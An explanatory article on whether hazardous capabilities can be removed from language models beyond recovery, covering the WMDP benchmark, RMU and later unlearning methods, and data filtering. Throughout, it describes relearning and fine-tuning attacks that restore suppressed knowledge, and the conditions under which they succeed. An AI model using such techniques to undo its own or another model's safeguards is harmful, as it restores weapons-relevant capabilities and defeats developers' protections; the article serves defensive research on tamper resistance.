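# Whether dangerous capabilities can be removed from AI models beyond recovery

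## What robust removal means, and the argument that it cannot be had

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. It can explain a diagnosis, write software and balance a chemical equation, and some of its abilities would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Developers mostly deal with this by training the model to refuse requests for such help, but the capability remains, and people keep finding ways around refusals. Some researchers therefore want a model that lacks the dangerous capability entirely, so that no prompt, further training or added information can bring it back. Critics answer that nobody can build such a model and keep it useful. Both sides cite experiments, and much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what "removed" should mean.

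### Where capabilities come from

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a huge collection of numbers that determine its output for any input. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained research models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, while commercial developers use trillions. Knowledge of chemistry accumulates in the weights without anyone programming it in, because it helps the model predict the next line of a chemistry textbook, and the harmless and hazardous knowledge accumulate together.

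Models pick up most of their core knowledge at this stage, according to evidence gathered in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), and developers find it hard to remove afterwards. A capability is also harder to locate than a fact. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) treats knowledge as fairly local and capabilities as arising from interactions among many pieces of knowledge, often from different subjects, which leaves them scattered through the weights.

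Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a much smaller, hand-picked set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to teach it to refuse some requests. It usually changes the model less than it seems to. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, describe the typical result as a thin "wrapper" over unchanged capabilities, and a little more fine-tuning can remove it.

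Who can do that depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and sells access. It can screen inputs and outputs, ban customers and withdraw a version, as OpenAI did in 2025 when outside testers found that an April update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. Casper and colleagues put the downloads of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at over three million a month, and OpenAI cannot recall any of those copies. Users can switch off any filter supplied with the model and fine-tune it on whatever they like. (Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which gives customers a more limited way to modify the model.) A safeguard for an open-weight model therefore has to be in the weights themselves, which is why most of the work on removal focuses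 on open-weight models.

### Suppression and robust removal

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. The idea began with privacy. If a person asks a company to delete her data after it has trained a model on them, the straightforward remedy is to train a new model without the data. A training procedure A run on a data set D gives the original model A(D), and the ideal replacement is A(D∖S), where S is the forget set, the examples to delete. Retraining from scratch costs too much, so an unlearning algorithm instead edits A(D) to approximate the result of retraining. The standard definition requires that, for any region of possible weights, editing and retraining have nearly the same probability of producing weights in that region, up to a factor e^ε and a small slack δ.

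*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) explains why the privacy definition is the wrong target for a dangerous capability. The paper uses "training" to mean lowering a model's error on the particular examples in its data, and "learning" to mean lowering its error on new examples of the same kind. If a developer deletes two circles and a star from a data set of shapes and retrains the model on the rest, the model will still recognise circles, because plenty remain in the data. It may no longer recognise the deleted star, because there were few stars. This result fully meets the privacy definition, but the developer has made no progress if the aim was to stop the model recognising circles.

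Triantafillou and colleagues propose the term "untraining" for removing the effect of particular examples. They would reserve "unlearning" for the more ambitious goal of matching a model that never trained on any example of the behaviour, including examples missing from the forget set. They concede that in practice we often can't list every such example. Still, the definition gives us a reference point, a model trained without the hazardous material, which we will call the never-trained baseline.

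Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, turn this into a problem that one can run on a computer. Their set-up starts from:

- a reference model, which has both the wanted and the unwanted capabilities;
- a forget set of examples showing what the model should lose;
- a retain set of examples showing what it should keep;
- a body of ordinary training text that nobody has labelled.

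The removal method takes these and returns a new model, which gets two scores. The retain evaluation measures the abilities the model was meant to keep, and the elicited forget evaluation measures what an attacker can still get out of it.

Elicitation is any effort to get a model to show a capability it does not show by default, by prompting, retraining or supplying information. Lee and colleagues retrain the model on the forget set several times with different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and record the highest score that any run reaches. They compare that score with the result of the same attack on the oracle, their name for the baseline that was never trained on the unwanted capability. The oracle is trained on the reference model's data after perfect filtering of everything directly related to that capability. In one of their test cases, the reference model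 was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, Korean is the capability to remove, and the oracle was trained only on the English.

Let F(M, b) be the highest forget score that a relearning run of size b gets from model M, and let O be the oracle. A model shows mere suppression when F(M, 0) is low, so it appears to lack the capability, but F(M, b) rises sharply above F(O, b) at small b. It shows robust removal when F(M, b) is no higher than F(O, b) for any b, meaning the capability is no easier to recover than in a model that never learned it. A model's default outputs are not enough to distinguish the two. Lee and colleagues tuned a reference model until its outputs matched the oracle's almost exactly, and it still relearned Korean much faster than the oracle did.

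F is the maximum over the attacks that people have tried, so a better attack can only raise it, and a good result is always provisional. The baseline also depends on what counts as "directly related". A model trained on all of general biology except the papers on dangerous pathogens will learn those papers quickly, whereas one trained on no biology will struggle. Both are never-trained baselines, but the first uses a narrower filter than the second, and they set very different standards.

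The distinction also matters for policy. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), written for policymakers as well as researchers, distinguishes between removing information from a model's parameters and keeping it out of the model's outputs. A regulator who asks for removal may well get only output suppression. The paper concludes that unlearning is not a general-purpose way to control what generative AI does.

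### A stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Testing removal on real weapons knowledge would require giving researchers a collection of it, so most experiments use a proxy benchmark, a test of related but less dangerous material. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants worked out how a model might assist an attacker, then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know along the way. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

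Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general textbook material, which a model should keep. The highest is actual instructions for a weapon, which they left out of their questions. The questions cover the middle level, such as expert-level virology and the groundwork for finding flaws in software. They chose topics that are precursors, neighbours or components of the most dangerous ones, reasoning that a model without the middle level would also lack most of the highest.

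Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25 per cent, and a removal method tries to push the model down to that score. Li and colleagues expect a model with a low score to lack the knowledge needed for misuse, but they do not call every high scorer dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. A low score alone cannot show that the knowledge is gone, because a model whose knowledge is merely suppressed also scores near 25 per cent until somebody retrains it.

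Li and colleagues released the benchmark with an unlearning method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU retrains the model so that hazardous text pushes its internal activity in a random direction, while harmless text produces much the same activity as before. WMDP scores fell, and the model mostly kept its general abilities. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that unlearning might be a practical way to reduce misuse, chiefly for closed models, where the provider could apply it before serving the model to the public. On their account, a user who talked such a model out of its refusals still wouldn't get hazardous knowledge from it, because the model would no longer have any.

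### The argument that removal cannot be had

The case against that hope comes from several places and rarely appears in one piece. Put together, it has three premises:

1. **Cheap recovery.** What training has built into a model is cheap to recover, whatever the developer does to the model afterwards.
2. **Entanglement.** Hazardous knowledge cannot be separated from useful knowledge.
3. **Re-derivation and lookup.** A capable model can work out what is missing, or look it up.

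Therefore no removal withstands elicitation.

Each premise rules out a way around the others. If edits after training leave recoverable traces, a developer can make deeper edits or keep the material out of pretraining. But under the entanglement premise, either approach also removes useful knowledge. Even if the developer accepts that loss or finds a way to make it small, the model or its user can re-derive the missing knowledge or look it up.

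The claim that a removed capability can be recovered with little further training has the most laboratory work behind it. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning repeatedly undoes the best safety training and unlearning methods within dozens of steps, each a single adjustment of the model's weights. Barez and colleagues attribute this to methods that mask a capability but leave most of the structure that produces it intact.

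Entanglement is easiest to see in computer security, where writing safe code and attacking code both require understanding how attacks work. Barez and colleagues add that a model stripped of detailed knowledge about vulnerabilities may fail to notice them in its own work, which would create a new hazard. Li and colleagues are far more hopeful about unlearning, but they grant that removing such knowledge could hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggest giving the unlearned model to the public and the full one to approved professionals.

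*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates re-derivation with a toy example. A cat is defined as a thing with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big, striped cat, and a zebra as a big, striped thing that gallops. Even if a developer removes "tiger" perfectly, the model must still know "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras, so a user only has to mention in the prompt that big, striped cats exist, and the model can reason about tigers again. More generally, if facts A and B together imply a dangerous fact C, deleting C does little to a model that knows A and B and can reason. Deleting A or B would damage whatever else relies on it, and weakening the model's reasoning altogether would ruin the product. The remaining option is to train the model to draw every inference except the one from A and B to C, but such a narrow exception looks likely to be shallow and easy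 to get around.

Lookup needs no logic at all. A model with a search tool can read the missing page.

Barez and colleagues hold something close to all three premises and speak of fundamental limits, but they conclude only that unlearning is one component of a wider safety effort and not a complete solution. They think it promising for deleting specific data. "No removal withstands elicitation" is a stronger claim, and it needs the premises to hold without exception. Several groups have looked for exceptions. O'Brien and colleagues report that models which never saw the hazardous material resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, which limits the premise of easy recovery to things the model once learned. They concede that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone placed it in the prompt. Lee and colleagues challenge the same premise by training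 a fresh network on an unlearned model's outputs, and in some cases the fresh network relearned about as slowly as the oracle. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) criticize the filtering result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, arguing that the absence of information from a model does not by itself guarantee slow recovery.

### Three meanings of "achievable"

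People who say that removal can or cannot be achieved may have any of three standards in mind.

**Absolute removal** means that no one can ever restore the capability. No network that can learn meets this standard. Even the never-trained baseline, which is as thorough a removal as anyone has proposed, would acquire the subject much as the unfiltered model did if someone kept training it on the withheld text. A network that could not learn would be safe from this, but an attacker with enough money could train another one instead. Casper and colleagues say that with enough fine-tuning on enough data anyone can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". The developer of a closed model can decline to retrain it on pathogens, but that protection comes from the developer's control of the weights and ends if someone steals them.

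If "no removal withstands elicitation" means that absolute removal is impossible, it is true, but it is equally true of a model that was never trained on biology, so it doesn't identify a weakness specific to unlearning or filtering. The unresolved dispute is about two weaker standards.

**Robust removal**, as defined above, requires that restoring the capability be at least as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it. This standard is fixed and can be tested by training such a model as a baseline, attacking both models in the same way and comparing the curves. But the baseline itself may be easy to teach. Casper and colleagues point out that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome that resistance, and they find it unclear how hard it is to get suitable training text. A model can also be made harder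 to teach than the baseline. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression of medical knowledge during the pretraining of a model with a billion weights. Matching an unfiltered model's performance on medical text then took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone.

**Sufficiently costly removal** requires that restoring the capability take more resources than a stated adversary has. Those resources may be computing time, skill, or the ability to find the right text to train on. The adversary must be stated because a teenager with a chat window, a criminal group with rented hardware and a copy of the weights, and a government laboratory with its own virologists have different resources, so the same model can meet the standard for one and fail it for another. A model can meet this standard without robust removal if even the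 shortened route back is beyond the adversary, and a model with robust removal can still fail it if the full route takes few resources.

The three premises affect these two standards differently. Cheap recovery, where it holds, rules out robust removal, because traces left in the weights let the model regain the capability with less training than the never-trained baseline needs. Lookup doesn't affect robust removal, since the baseline can read the same web page, but it threatens sufficient cost, because recovering the capability may take no more than a search. Entanglement affects how much of the model's other capabilities the developer loses in meeting either standard. Anyone can meet either standard by damaging the model badly enough. For example, a network of random weights contains no virology and takes a very long time to train. A low elicited forget score therefore means little without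 the retain score.

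## Why unlearned capabilities come back after a little retraining

Researchers can test whether unlearned capabilities are easy to recover by briefly retraining an unlearned model and checking which capabilities return. These tests usually include RMU, the unlearning method that Li, Pan and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark in 2024.

### What RMU changes in a model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer takes as its input. To apply RMU, the developer picks a few layers in the middle of the stack, draws a random direction u, chooses a length c, and sets aside a frozen copy of the original model. Training then looks for weights that make this sum small:

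L = mean of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × mean of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the retain set

Here h(t) is the edited model's activation for the token t, and h₀(t) is the frozen copy's. The first part falls as the activations for hazardous text move towards one meaningless vector. The second part rises as the activations for harmless text move away from the frozen copy's, and α sets how much the second part counts. At each step the training program runs some hazardous and some harmless text through the model, computes the sum, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A few hundred steps are enough. Lee and colleagues used 500 when they applied RMU to Korean.

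The later layers then receive much the same input whichever hazardous question the user asks, so they have little to base an answer on, and multiple-choice scores fall towards chance. But the training loss includes no term for how easily someone could undo the changes to the weights.

Other methods of the same generation act on the model's predictions. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the forget set badly, and gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. Maximum entropy trains the model to assign equal probability to all possible next tokens on text from the forget set. When Lee and colleagues applied it to Korean, the model's loss on Korean text (the average penalty for poor predictions) rose from 3.5 to 12.4, about what blind guessing would give. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99, so judged by default behaviour, the removal was nearly ideal.

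Several groups found in 2024 that unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge rather than removing it, and that a little retraining brings most of it back. Deeb and Roger had a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. The retraining text contained almost no information about the held-out facts, so a model that had lost them should have kept guessing. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that recovery rates instead exceeded 88 per cent. It also cites work in which fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless tasks accidentally undid the unlearning.

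### Matching the never-trained model exactly

These methods may fail because their targets are crude. A model that was never trained on Korean does not respond to it with random vectors or perfectly uniform predictions. It makes its own characteristic errors, and an edit that reproduced them might withstand retraining. Lee and colleagues tested this ideal case by using the never-trained baseline (their oracle) as the target.

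They did it in two domains with small models they trained themselves. In the language domain, the English and Korean pairing already described, the models had 100 million weights. In the arithmetic domain, the models had 300 million weights and were trained on about 100 million tokens. The capability to remove was multiplication and division. The reference model learned all four operations, mixed in with English text, while the oracle's arithmetic data covered only addition and subtraction.

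Lee and colleagues then used each oracle as the teacher for two students. One student started as a copy of the reference model, with Korean (or multiplication) already in its weights, and the other started from random weights. The researchers trained both to reproduce the oracle's next-token probabilities on both the forget and retain domains. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between each student's probabilities and the oracle's, which is zero when the two sets are identical, fell nearly to zero. A user who could read only the outputs could not have told either student from the oracle.

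Lee and colleagues then ran the attack, fine-tuning both students and the oracle on the forget domain for 500 steps. This used about two million tokens for arithmetic and about eight million for Korean, which was less than one per cent of the Korean that the reference model had originally been trained on. They tried ten learning rates, from one millionth to one thousandth, and measured progress every five steps.

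The student that started from the original weights regained the capability quickly, in both domains and at every learning rate, while the student that started from random weights relearned it slowly, with a relearning curve close to the oracle's. All three models gave nearly the same outputs before the attack, so the difference must come from their weights.

This result is strong evidence against trying to remove a capability by training a model on chosen outputs. If copying the oracle's own outputs leaves the capability easy to recover, a better choice of outputs is unlikely to help. The main limitation is scale. The models are tiny by commercial standards, and Korean was half of the reference model's training data, a far larger share than virology has in any commercial model.

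A piece of mathematics in Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, helps to explain why outputs are such a poor guide. Suppose an attacker takes one small training step. Let S be the model's score on the forbidden subject, η the size of the step, and g the gradient, the direction in which the attacker's data pushes the weights. Let P(g) be the part of g that lies along directions affecting S, and K a limit on how fast S can change. Then, for small steps,

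gain in S ≤ η · K · ‖P(g)‖ + a remainder of order η²

The current value of S does not appear on the right-hand side of the bound. A model that scores zero can still have a large P(g), and the bound then allows its score to rise quickly. Li, Wang and colleagues show this with a toy network in which two models have identical outputs but improve at different rates from the same step.

### Why a fresh network helps, and what it costs

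Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Nobody with a real unlearning problem has an oracle to distil from, because producing one requires filtering all the data and training again from scratch. Distillation is therefore practical only if an ordinary unlearned model can serve as the teacher.

Lee and colleagues applied gradient difference, maximum entropy and RMU to their reference models, then distilled each result into a network with random weights. The distilled models relearned the forget domain much more slowly than their teachers did, and some came close to the oracle. How well a student resisted retraining depended on the quality of its teacher. In arithmetic, maximum entropy left a teacher with 80 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3 per cent on the operations it was meant to lose. RMU left one with 62 per cent and 6.8 per cent, and its student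 resisted retraining less well.

It is fairly clear that this works because a fresh student network can learn only what the teacher's outputs express. If the teacher responds to all Korean text with nearly uniform predictions, its outputs contain almost no information about Korean grammar or vocabulary, so the student never builds the internal machinery for them. The teacher still has that machinery, but the student does not inherit the teacher's weights.

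Distilling the unlearned model into a student requires another training run, which in these experiments took as many updates as the original pretraining. But unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas data filtering requires a decision about every document. Some developers distil their large models anyway, to get smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and they would only need to add an unlearning step beforehand.

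To find something between a light edit and a full restart, Lee and colleagues tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), mixes random noise N into the unlearned weights θ:

damaged weights = (1 − α)·θ + α·β·N

The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until it recovers 95 per cent of the wanted performance or has gone through the pretraining data once. With α at 0 the network is unchanged, and with α and β both at 1 it starts from scratch. Raising α increased both robustness and the computing required. For Korean the two rose roughly in proportion, while for arithmetic little changed until α reached 0.55. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent as much computing.

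The results on hazardous knowledge are weaker. For WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model trained on two trillion tokens, but could use only 300 million tokens for the repair, 0.015 per cent of the original amount. With α at 0.25, the repaired model resisted retraining better than the plain unlearned one but lost about five points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. With α at 0.6, which worked well in the small experiments, its MMLU score fell from 55 per cent to 25, the score expected from guessing. Rival methods balanced robustness and general ability about as well. Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of repair training and expect a company with the original data to do better. That is plausible, but so far the evidence that UNDO can match the oracle comes from the experiments on Korean and arithmetic.

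### What retraining restores

The oracle-matching experiment traces the problem to the weights but doesn't identify which property of the weights causes it. Several explanations are possible, and they lead to different advice for developers.

The simplest explanation is that unlearning does what Jain and colleagues found fine-tuning does, which is to add a thin wrapper over a structure that stays intact. Lee and colleagues interpret their own results in much the same way. This explanation fits the UNDO curves well, since more damage to the old weights gave more robustness. If it is right, the developer has to destroy the structure and then rebuild whatever else depended on it.

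More specifically, unlearning may add an inhibitor, a small learned mechanism that detects hazardous text and suppresses the answer. Retraining would then only have to break the inhibitor. This would explain Deeb and Roger's result, because retraining on one set of facts would disable the inhibitor for the others too. It would also explain the accidental recoveries, because harmless fine-tuning could disturb the mechanism. If this account is right, developers might make recovery harder by installing several inhibitors that do not fail together, even though the knowledge would still be in the model.

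Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, attribute the return of unlearned capabilities to collateral damage. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris. Unlearning could make "Paris" a less likely answer by removing the fact, but also by disrupting the model's concept of "capital" or its expectation that a name follows "is". In a Llama model with about a billion weights, Sondej and Yang compared the weight changes that unlearning different sentences would cause. The change for "The capital of France is Paris" affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 per cent as strongly as its own target. Most of the unlearning therefore affects general concepts that thousands of other facts share. An attacker who retrains the model on other facts repairs those concepts, and the model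 can then recall the "forgotten" fact because the unlearning had changed little that was specific to it.

If this account is right, unlearning that does no general damage should survive retraining. Sondej and Yang ran unlearning 50 times, each time recording the WMDP score when the loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1 per cent, then continued unlearning before retraining the model. Retraining reversed the later unlearning but raised the score no higher than the recorded level. Deeb and Roger had allowed much more disruption, 5 per cent, which may explain why hardly anything survived their test. However, Sondej and Yang found the 0.1 per cent threshold by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held in their runs, and it may well be different for another model.

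Xiao and colleagues turned the idea into something measurable. They recorded activations in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, and used principal component analysis to rank the directions in which activations vary from text to text. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Unlearning mostly moves activations along these dominant directions, and retraining mostly moves them back, often by more than 90 per cent. The many minor directions change little during unlearning, but what change there is tends to stay. Their simplified model of training gives, for a direction with variance σ² after T steps of retraining,

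fraction recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

where c is a constant (unrelated to RMU's). If one direction has a hundred times the variance of another, then by the time the first has recovered 99 per cent of its change, the second has recovered about 4.5 per cent. The derivation assumes that the weights move only a little and that the attacker's text varies in the same ways as the forget set. Real training obeys the first assumption only roughly, and attackers can choose their text.

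Another possible explanation is that retraining works best when its text looks like the unlearned text, whatever the subject. Sondej and Yang's comparisons offer some support for this. The same fact about Paris shared 54 per cent of the weight change in German and 48 per cent in Spanish, but only 16 per cent in Russian and 4 per cent in Portuguese. A different fact in the same English sentence pattern overlapped far more than the identical fact in Portuguese. Wording cannot be the whole explanation, because related facts still overlapped when Sondej and Yang rephrased the sentences without "is". But a developer who tests a model against only one style of retraining text may overestimate how well the unlearning holds up.

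Lee and colleagues guarded against this in their WMDP tests by trying seven attacks, using raw documents, questions and answers, mixtures with Wikipedia, and short and long passages. Different attacks defeated different methods. One defence, RepNoise, resisted several of them but did much worse when the attacker slightly perturbed the weights before retraining. They mention the same pattern for TAR, an earlier tamper-resistance method, which withstood most of the attacks its developers tried, though a few attacks defeated it completely.

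These explanations overlap, and more than one may be true. Oracle matching provides some evidence against the damage account. The student that started from the original weights predicted English as the oracle did, so it had presumably suffered little general damage, yet it still relearned Korean fast. Avoiding damage may be necessary for robustness but not sufficient, at least when the capability to be removed is as broad as a language.

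### Methods that claim to withstand retraining

Sondej and Yang based their method, CIR, on the damage account. It developed from MUDMAN, another 2025 method with Sondej as first author. MUDMAN simulates an attacker's retraining during unlearning, and it changes a weight only if the updates for removing hazardous knowledge and preserving ordinary abilities would move that weight in the same direction. Sondej and Yang found that masking individual weights in this way reduces the damage but still leaves a good deal of it. In their France example, the unwanted effect on other capitals was still 33 per cent of the intended effect. Masking whole rows and columns of the weight matrix reduced it to 5 per cent.

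The update to a weight matrix is the product of the incoming activations and the gradients that come back from the output. Before multiplying them, CIR removes what each has in common across texts, namely its average and its dominant directions (24 for activations and 36 for gradients). What remains is mostly specific to the fact being unlearned. Sondej and Yang combine CIR with their own unlearning objective, MLP breaking, which pushes the outputs of a layer's MLP modules away from their original values. These modules are thought to store most factual knowledge.

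Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with selected WMDP questions, 112 on biology and 165 on computer security, and wrote three short sentences per question as the forget set. They stopped unlearning as soon as the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 per cent. They then used Deeb and Roger's attack, retraining the model for 100 passes on four-fifths of the facts and testing it on the remaining fifth. CIR lowered the score after the attack 80 times as much as the best older method in biology, and 30 times as much in computer security. These ratios are less impressive than they sound, because the older methods' lasting reductions were close to zero. Under the same 0.1 per cent limit, none of those methods lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so Sondej and Yang allowed them 3 per cent for the comparison.

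Xiao and colleagues provide more useful evidence because they independently report absolute scores for CIR, which they used as a baseline. They kept the same model, selection of questions and kind of attack. Their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning objective, so that unlearning mostly acts on the minor directions, which retraining restores slowly. They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training technique that favours weights where small changes have little effect on the model's behaviour. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that the model assigned to the correct answer, where guessing gives 25.

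| Method | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after retraining | Security, after unlearning | Security, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.0 | – | 57.6 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 29.0 | 69.0 | 25.1 | 57.0 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU with CIR | 27.9 | 47.6 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| MLP breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
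| MLP breaking with CIR and SAM | 25.9 | 31.4 | 26.2 | 28.5 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Gradient ascent and RMU perform as the 2024 studies suggest they would. RMU also badly damages the model here, lowering MMLU from 65 per cent to 53 in the security runs and 46 in the biology runs. The original form of CIR works well in biology, where retraining brings the model back only to 30 per cent and MMLU barely changes. In computer security, the model recovers to 37 per cent, regaining about half of what it had lost. CIR also transfers less well to other methods than its description suggests. It gives little protection when combined with RMU, and MLP breaking without CIR gives even less, so the good results depend on using CIR and MLP breaking together.

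The outside test was not fully independent, since Xiao and colleagues reused Sondej and Yang's question set and stopping rule, but they also tested two other models. After retraining, CIR scored 30 per cent on security and 33 per cent on biology in Gemma2-9B, and 42 and 36 per cent in Qwen3-8B. So the effect is not limited to Llama, though it varies a good deal.

The evidence for MCU is weaker, and it comes from the people who proposed it. On its own, MCU improved the WMDP scores after retraining by less than four points. It helped more when added to CIR, but on security questions SAM helped even more. Xiao and colleagues chose the number of directions to remove by looking for low scores after retraining, which tends to make a method look better than it is. This choice mattered a lot in biology. Removing two directions gave 36.7 per cent after the attack, worse than CIR alone, while removing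 four gave 24.3 per cent. The test sets are also small. The biology set is a fifth of 144 questions, or about 29, so a gap of three points is about one question.

In another test, the attacker had the original model and trained the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. CIR with MCU stayed at 28 to 29 per cent, while gradient ascent went straight back to around 60 per cent. This is an informative stress test, although anyone in that position could use the original model instead.

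Gradient sealing, a method from Li, Wang and colleagues, tries to shrink P(g) in the inequality given earlier. A layer of a modern language model contains thousands of gates. Each takes in a number, and when that number is far below zero the gate is practically shut. Small changes to the weights feeding a shut gate have almost no effect on the output, so training hardly changes those weights. The developer first trains a throwaway copy of the model briefly on a sample of the forbidden subject and notes which gates open wider as the copy learns. The developer then goes back to the original weights and trains the model so that hazardous text pushes those gates towards shut, alongside the usual suppression and retain training.

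The test of gradient sealing used Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion weights, and separate documents for defence and attack. The attack used 150 updates of 16 examples each, at a single learning rate. Late in the attack, the sealed model scored 34.1 per cent on WMDP biology, against 65.4 for the unprotected model, and 30.2 on cybersecurity, against 43.8. But plain RMU scored 34.8 on biology in the same test and slightly beat gradient sealing on the other two biology measures. Since RMU failed under Xiao and colleagues' longer attack, the most likely explanation is that 150 updates at one learning rate are too weak an attack to distinguish a robust method from a fragile one. Differences in the models and retraining texts could also contribute.

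Li, Wang and colleagues ran a second test with TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. The models had never seen these authors, so the aim was to stop them learning something new, which is more ambitious than unlearning. For a Llama model with a billion weights, the highest extraction score an attacker could reach without spoiling the model was 28 per cent with sealing and 50 per cent without. For the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, sealing did not help when attacker and defender had different facts about the same authors. Halfway through the attack, the score was 93 per cent with the defence and 91 per cent without. Sealing lowered the score to 45 per cent when both had the same facts, but a defender cannot count on guessing the attacker's data. The sealing is also only partial. On forbidden text, the selected gates in a two-billion-weight model became about 24 per cent less responsive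 on average, which leaves plenty for training to work with. These figures, too, come from the method's own developers.

### Whether cheap and robust can go together

Bruce Lee, first author on the distillation paper, suspects that nobody will find a robust method that needs little compute. He reasons that training builds weights that are useful for prediction in general, and that each capability draws on many of them rather than sitting in its own module. To remove a capability for good, a developer has to reorganise much of the network, and the more that has to change, the more compute it takes. He allows that low-compute suppression may be good enough against weaker adversaries.

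CIR is the best evidence against his pessimism. It unlearned the 112 biology facts in about four minutes on one graphics processor, and in the outside test the score after retraining stayed within five points of random guessing. If this result held for hazardous knowledge generally, he would be wrong.

But the two sides have been removing different things. Lee and colleagues removed a language and two arithmetic operations, while Sondej and Yang removed a list of facts that each fit into a sentence. Facts are more local than skills, as Barez and colleagues pointed out, and CIR relies on this by discarding everything a fact has in common with other text. Sondej and Yang doubt that CIR would work on general tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the relevant activity is common across texts and would be discarded. They also expect that real protection in biology and cybersecurity would require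 unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. The existing text collections for this purpose contain mostly harmless material, and better ones would take experts a great deal of work and be dangerous to publish. The weaker results on security questions may be an early sign of trouble, although Sondej and Yang partly attribute them to questions that a model can guess, for instance by choosing the longest option.

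The attacks also differ. Lee and colleagues let the attacker train on the forbidden subject itself and compared the model's speed of learning with the oracle's. In the CIR tests, the attacker trained on neighbouring facts, which shows whether traces of the held-out facts remain in the weights, but not how quickly the model would learn those facts from a text that contains them. Training on such a text may simply teach the model the answers. Even with the neighbouring facts, the gradient ascent model in the table ended up scoring above the original model in biology. There is also no version of Llama-3.1-8B that was never trained on the hazardous material, so the score expected from guessing has to serve as the baseline.

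On this evidence, it is well established that a little retraining recovers capabilities removed by the standard methods of 2024. It also seems to recover broad capabilities after any edit that leaves most of the old weights in place. It is doubtful that it recovers short lists of facts, at least in biology. The small Korean and arithmetic models would be good for testing the remaining questions, because they come with an oracle and take little compute to attack. One could run CIR on them and see whether its curve is closer to the oracle's or the old weights'.

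## Keeping the knowledge out during training

The premise that removed knowledge is easy to recover applies only to knowledge the model once learned. If the developer removes the hazardous text from the training data, the model has nothing to recover, and an attacker has to teach it the subject from scratch. This is why the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts data filtering among the most durable defences available for open-weight models.

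A perfect filter would give robust removal by definition, since the filtered model would be the baseline, a model never trained on the hazardous documents. Real filters miss some of these documents, so a filtered model may know more than the baseline. Even the baseline may be so quick to learn the hazardous knowledge that matching it gives little protection.

### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues needed a filter that could run on hundreds of millions of documents without much computing, so they built one with two stages. The first is a keyword list. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extracted technical terms from the 24,453 documents that come with WMDP as examples of hazardous biology, and a program searched every training document for those terms. About 92 per cent of the documents contained too few of the terms to be flagged and went straight into the training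 data. The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that they fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and from everything else. It gives each flagged document a probability of being hazardous, and the filter drops those above a set threshold. A hospital leaflet about pathogens might well be flagged, but the classifier should let it through. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computing used to train the model.

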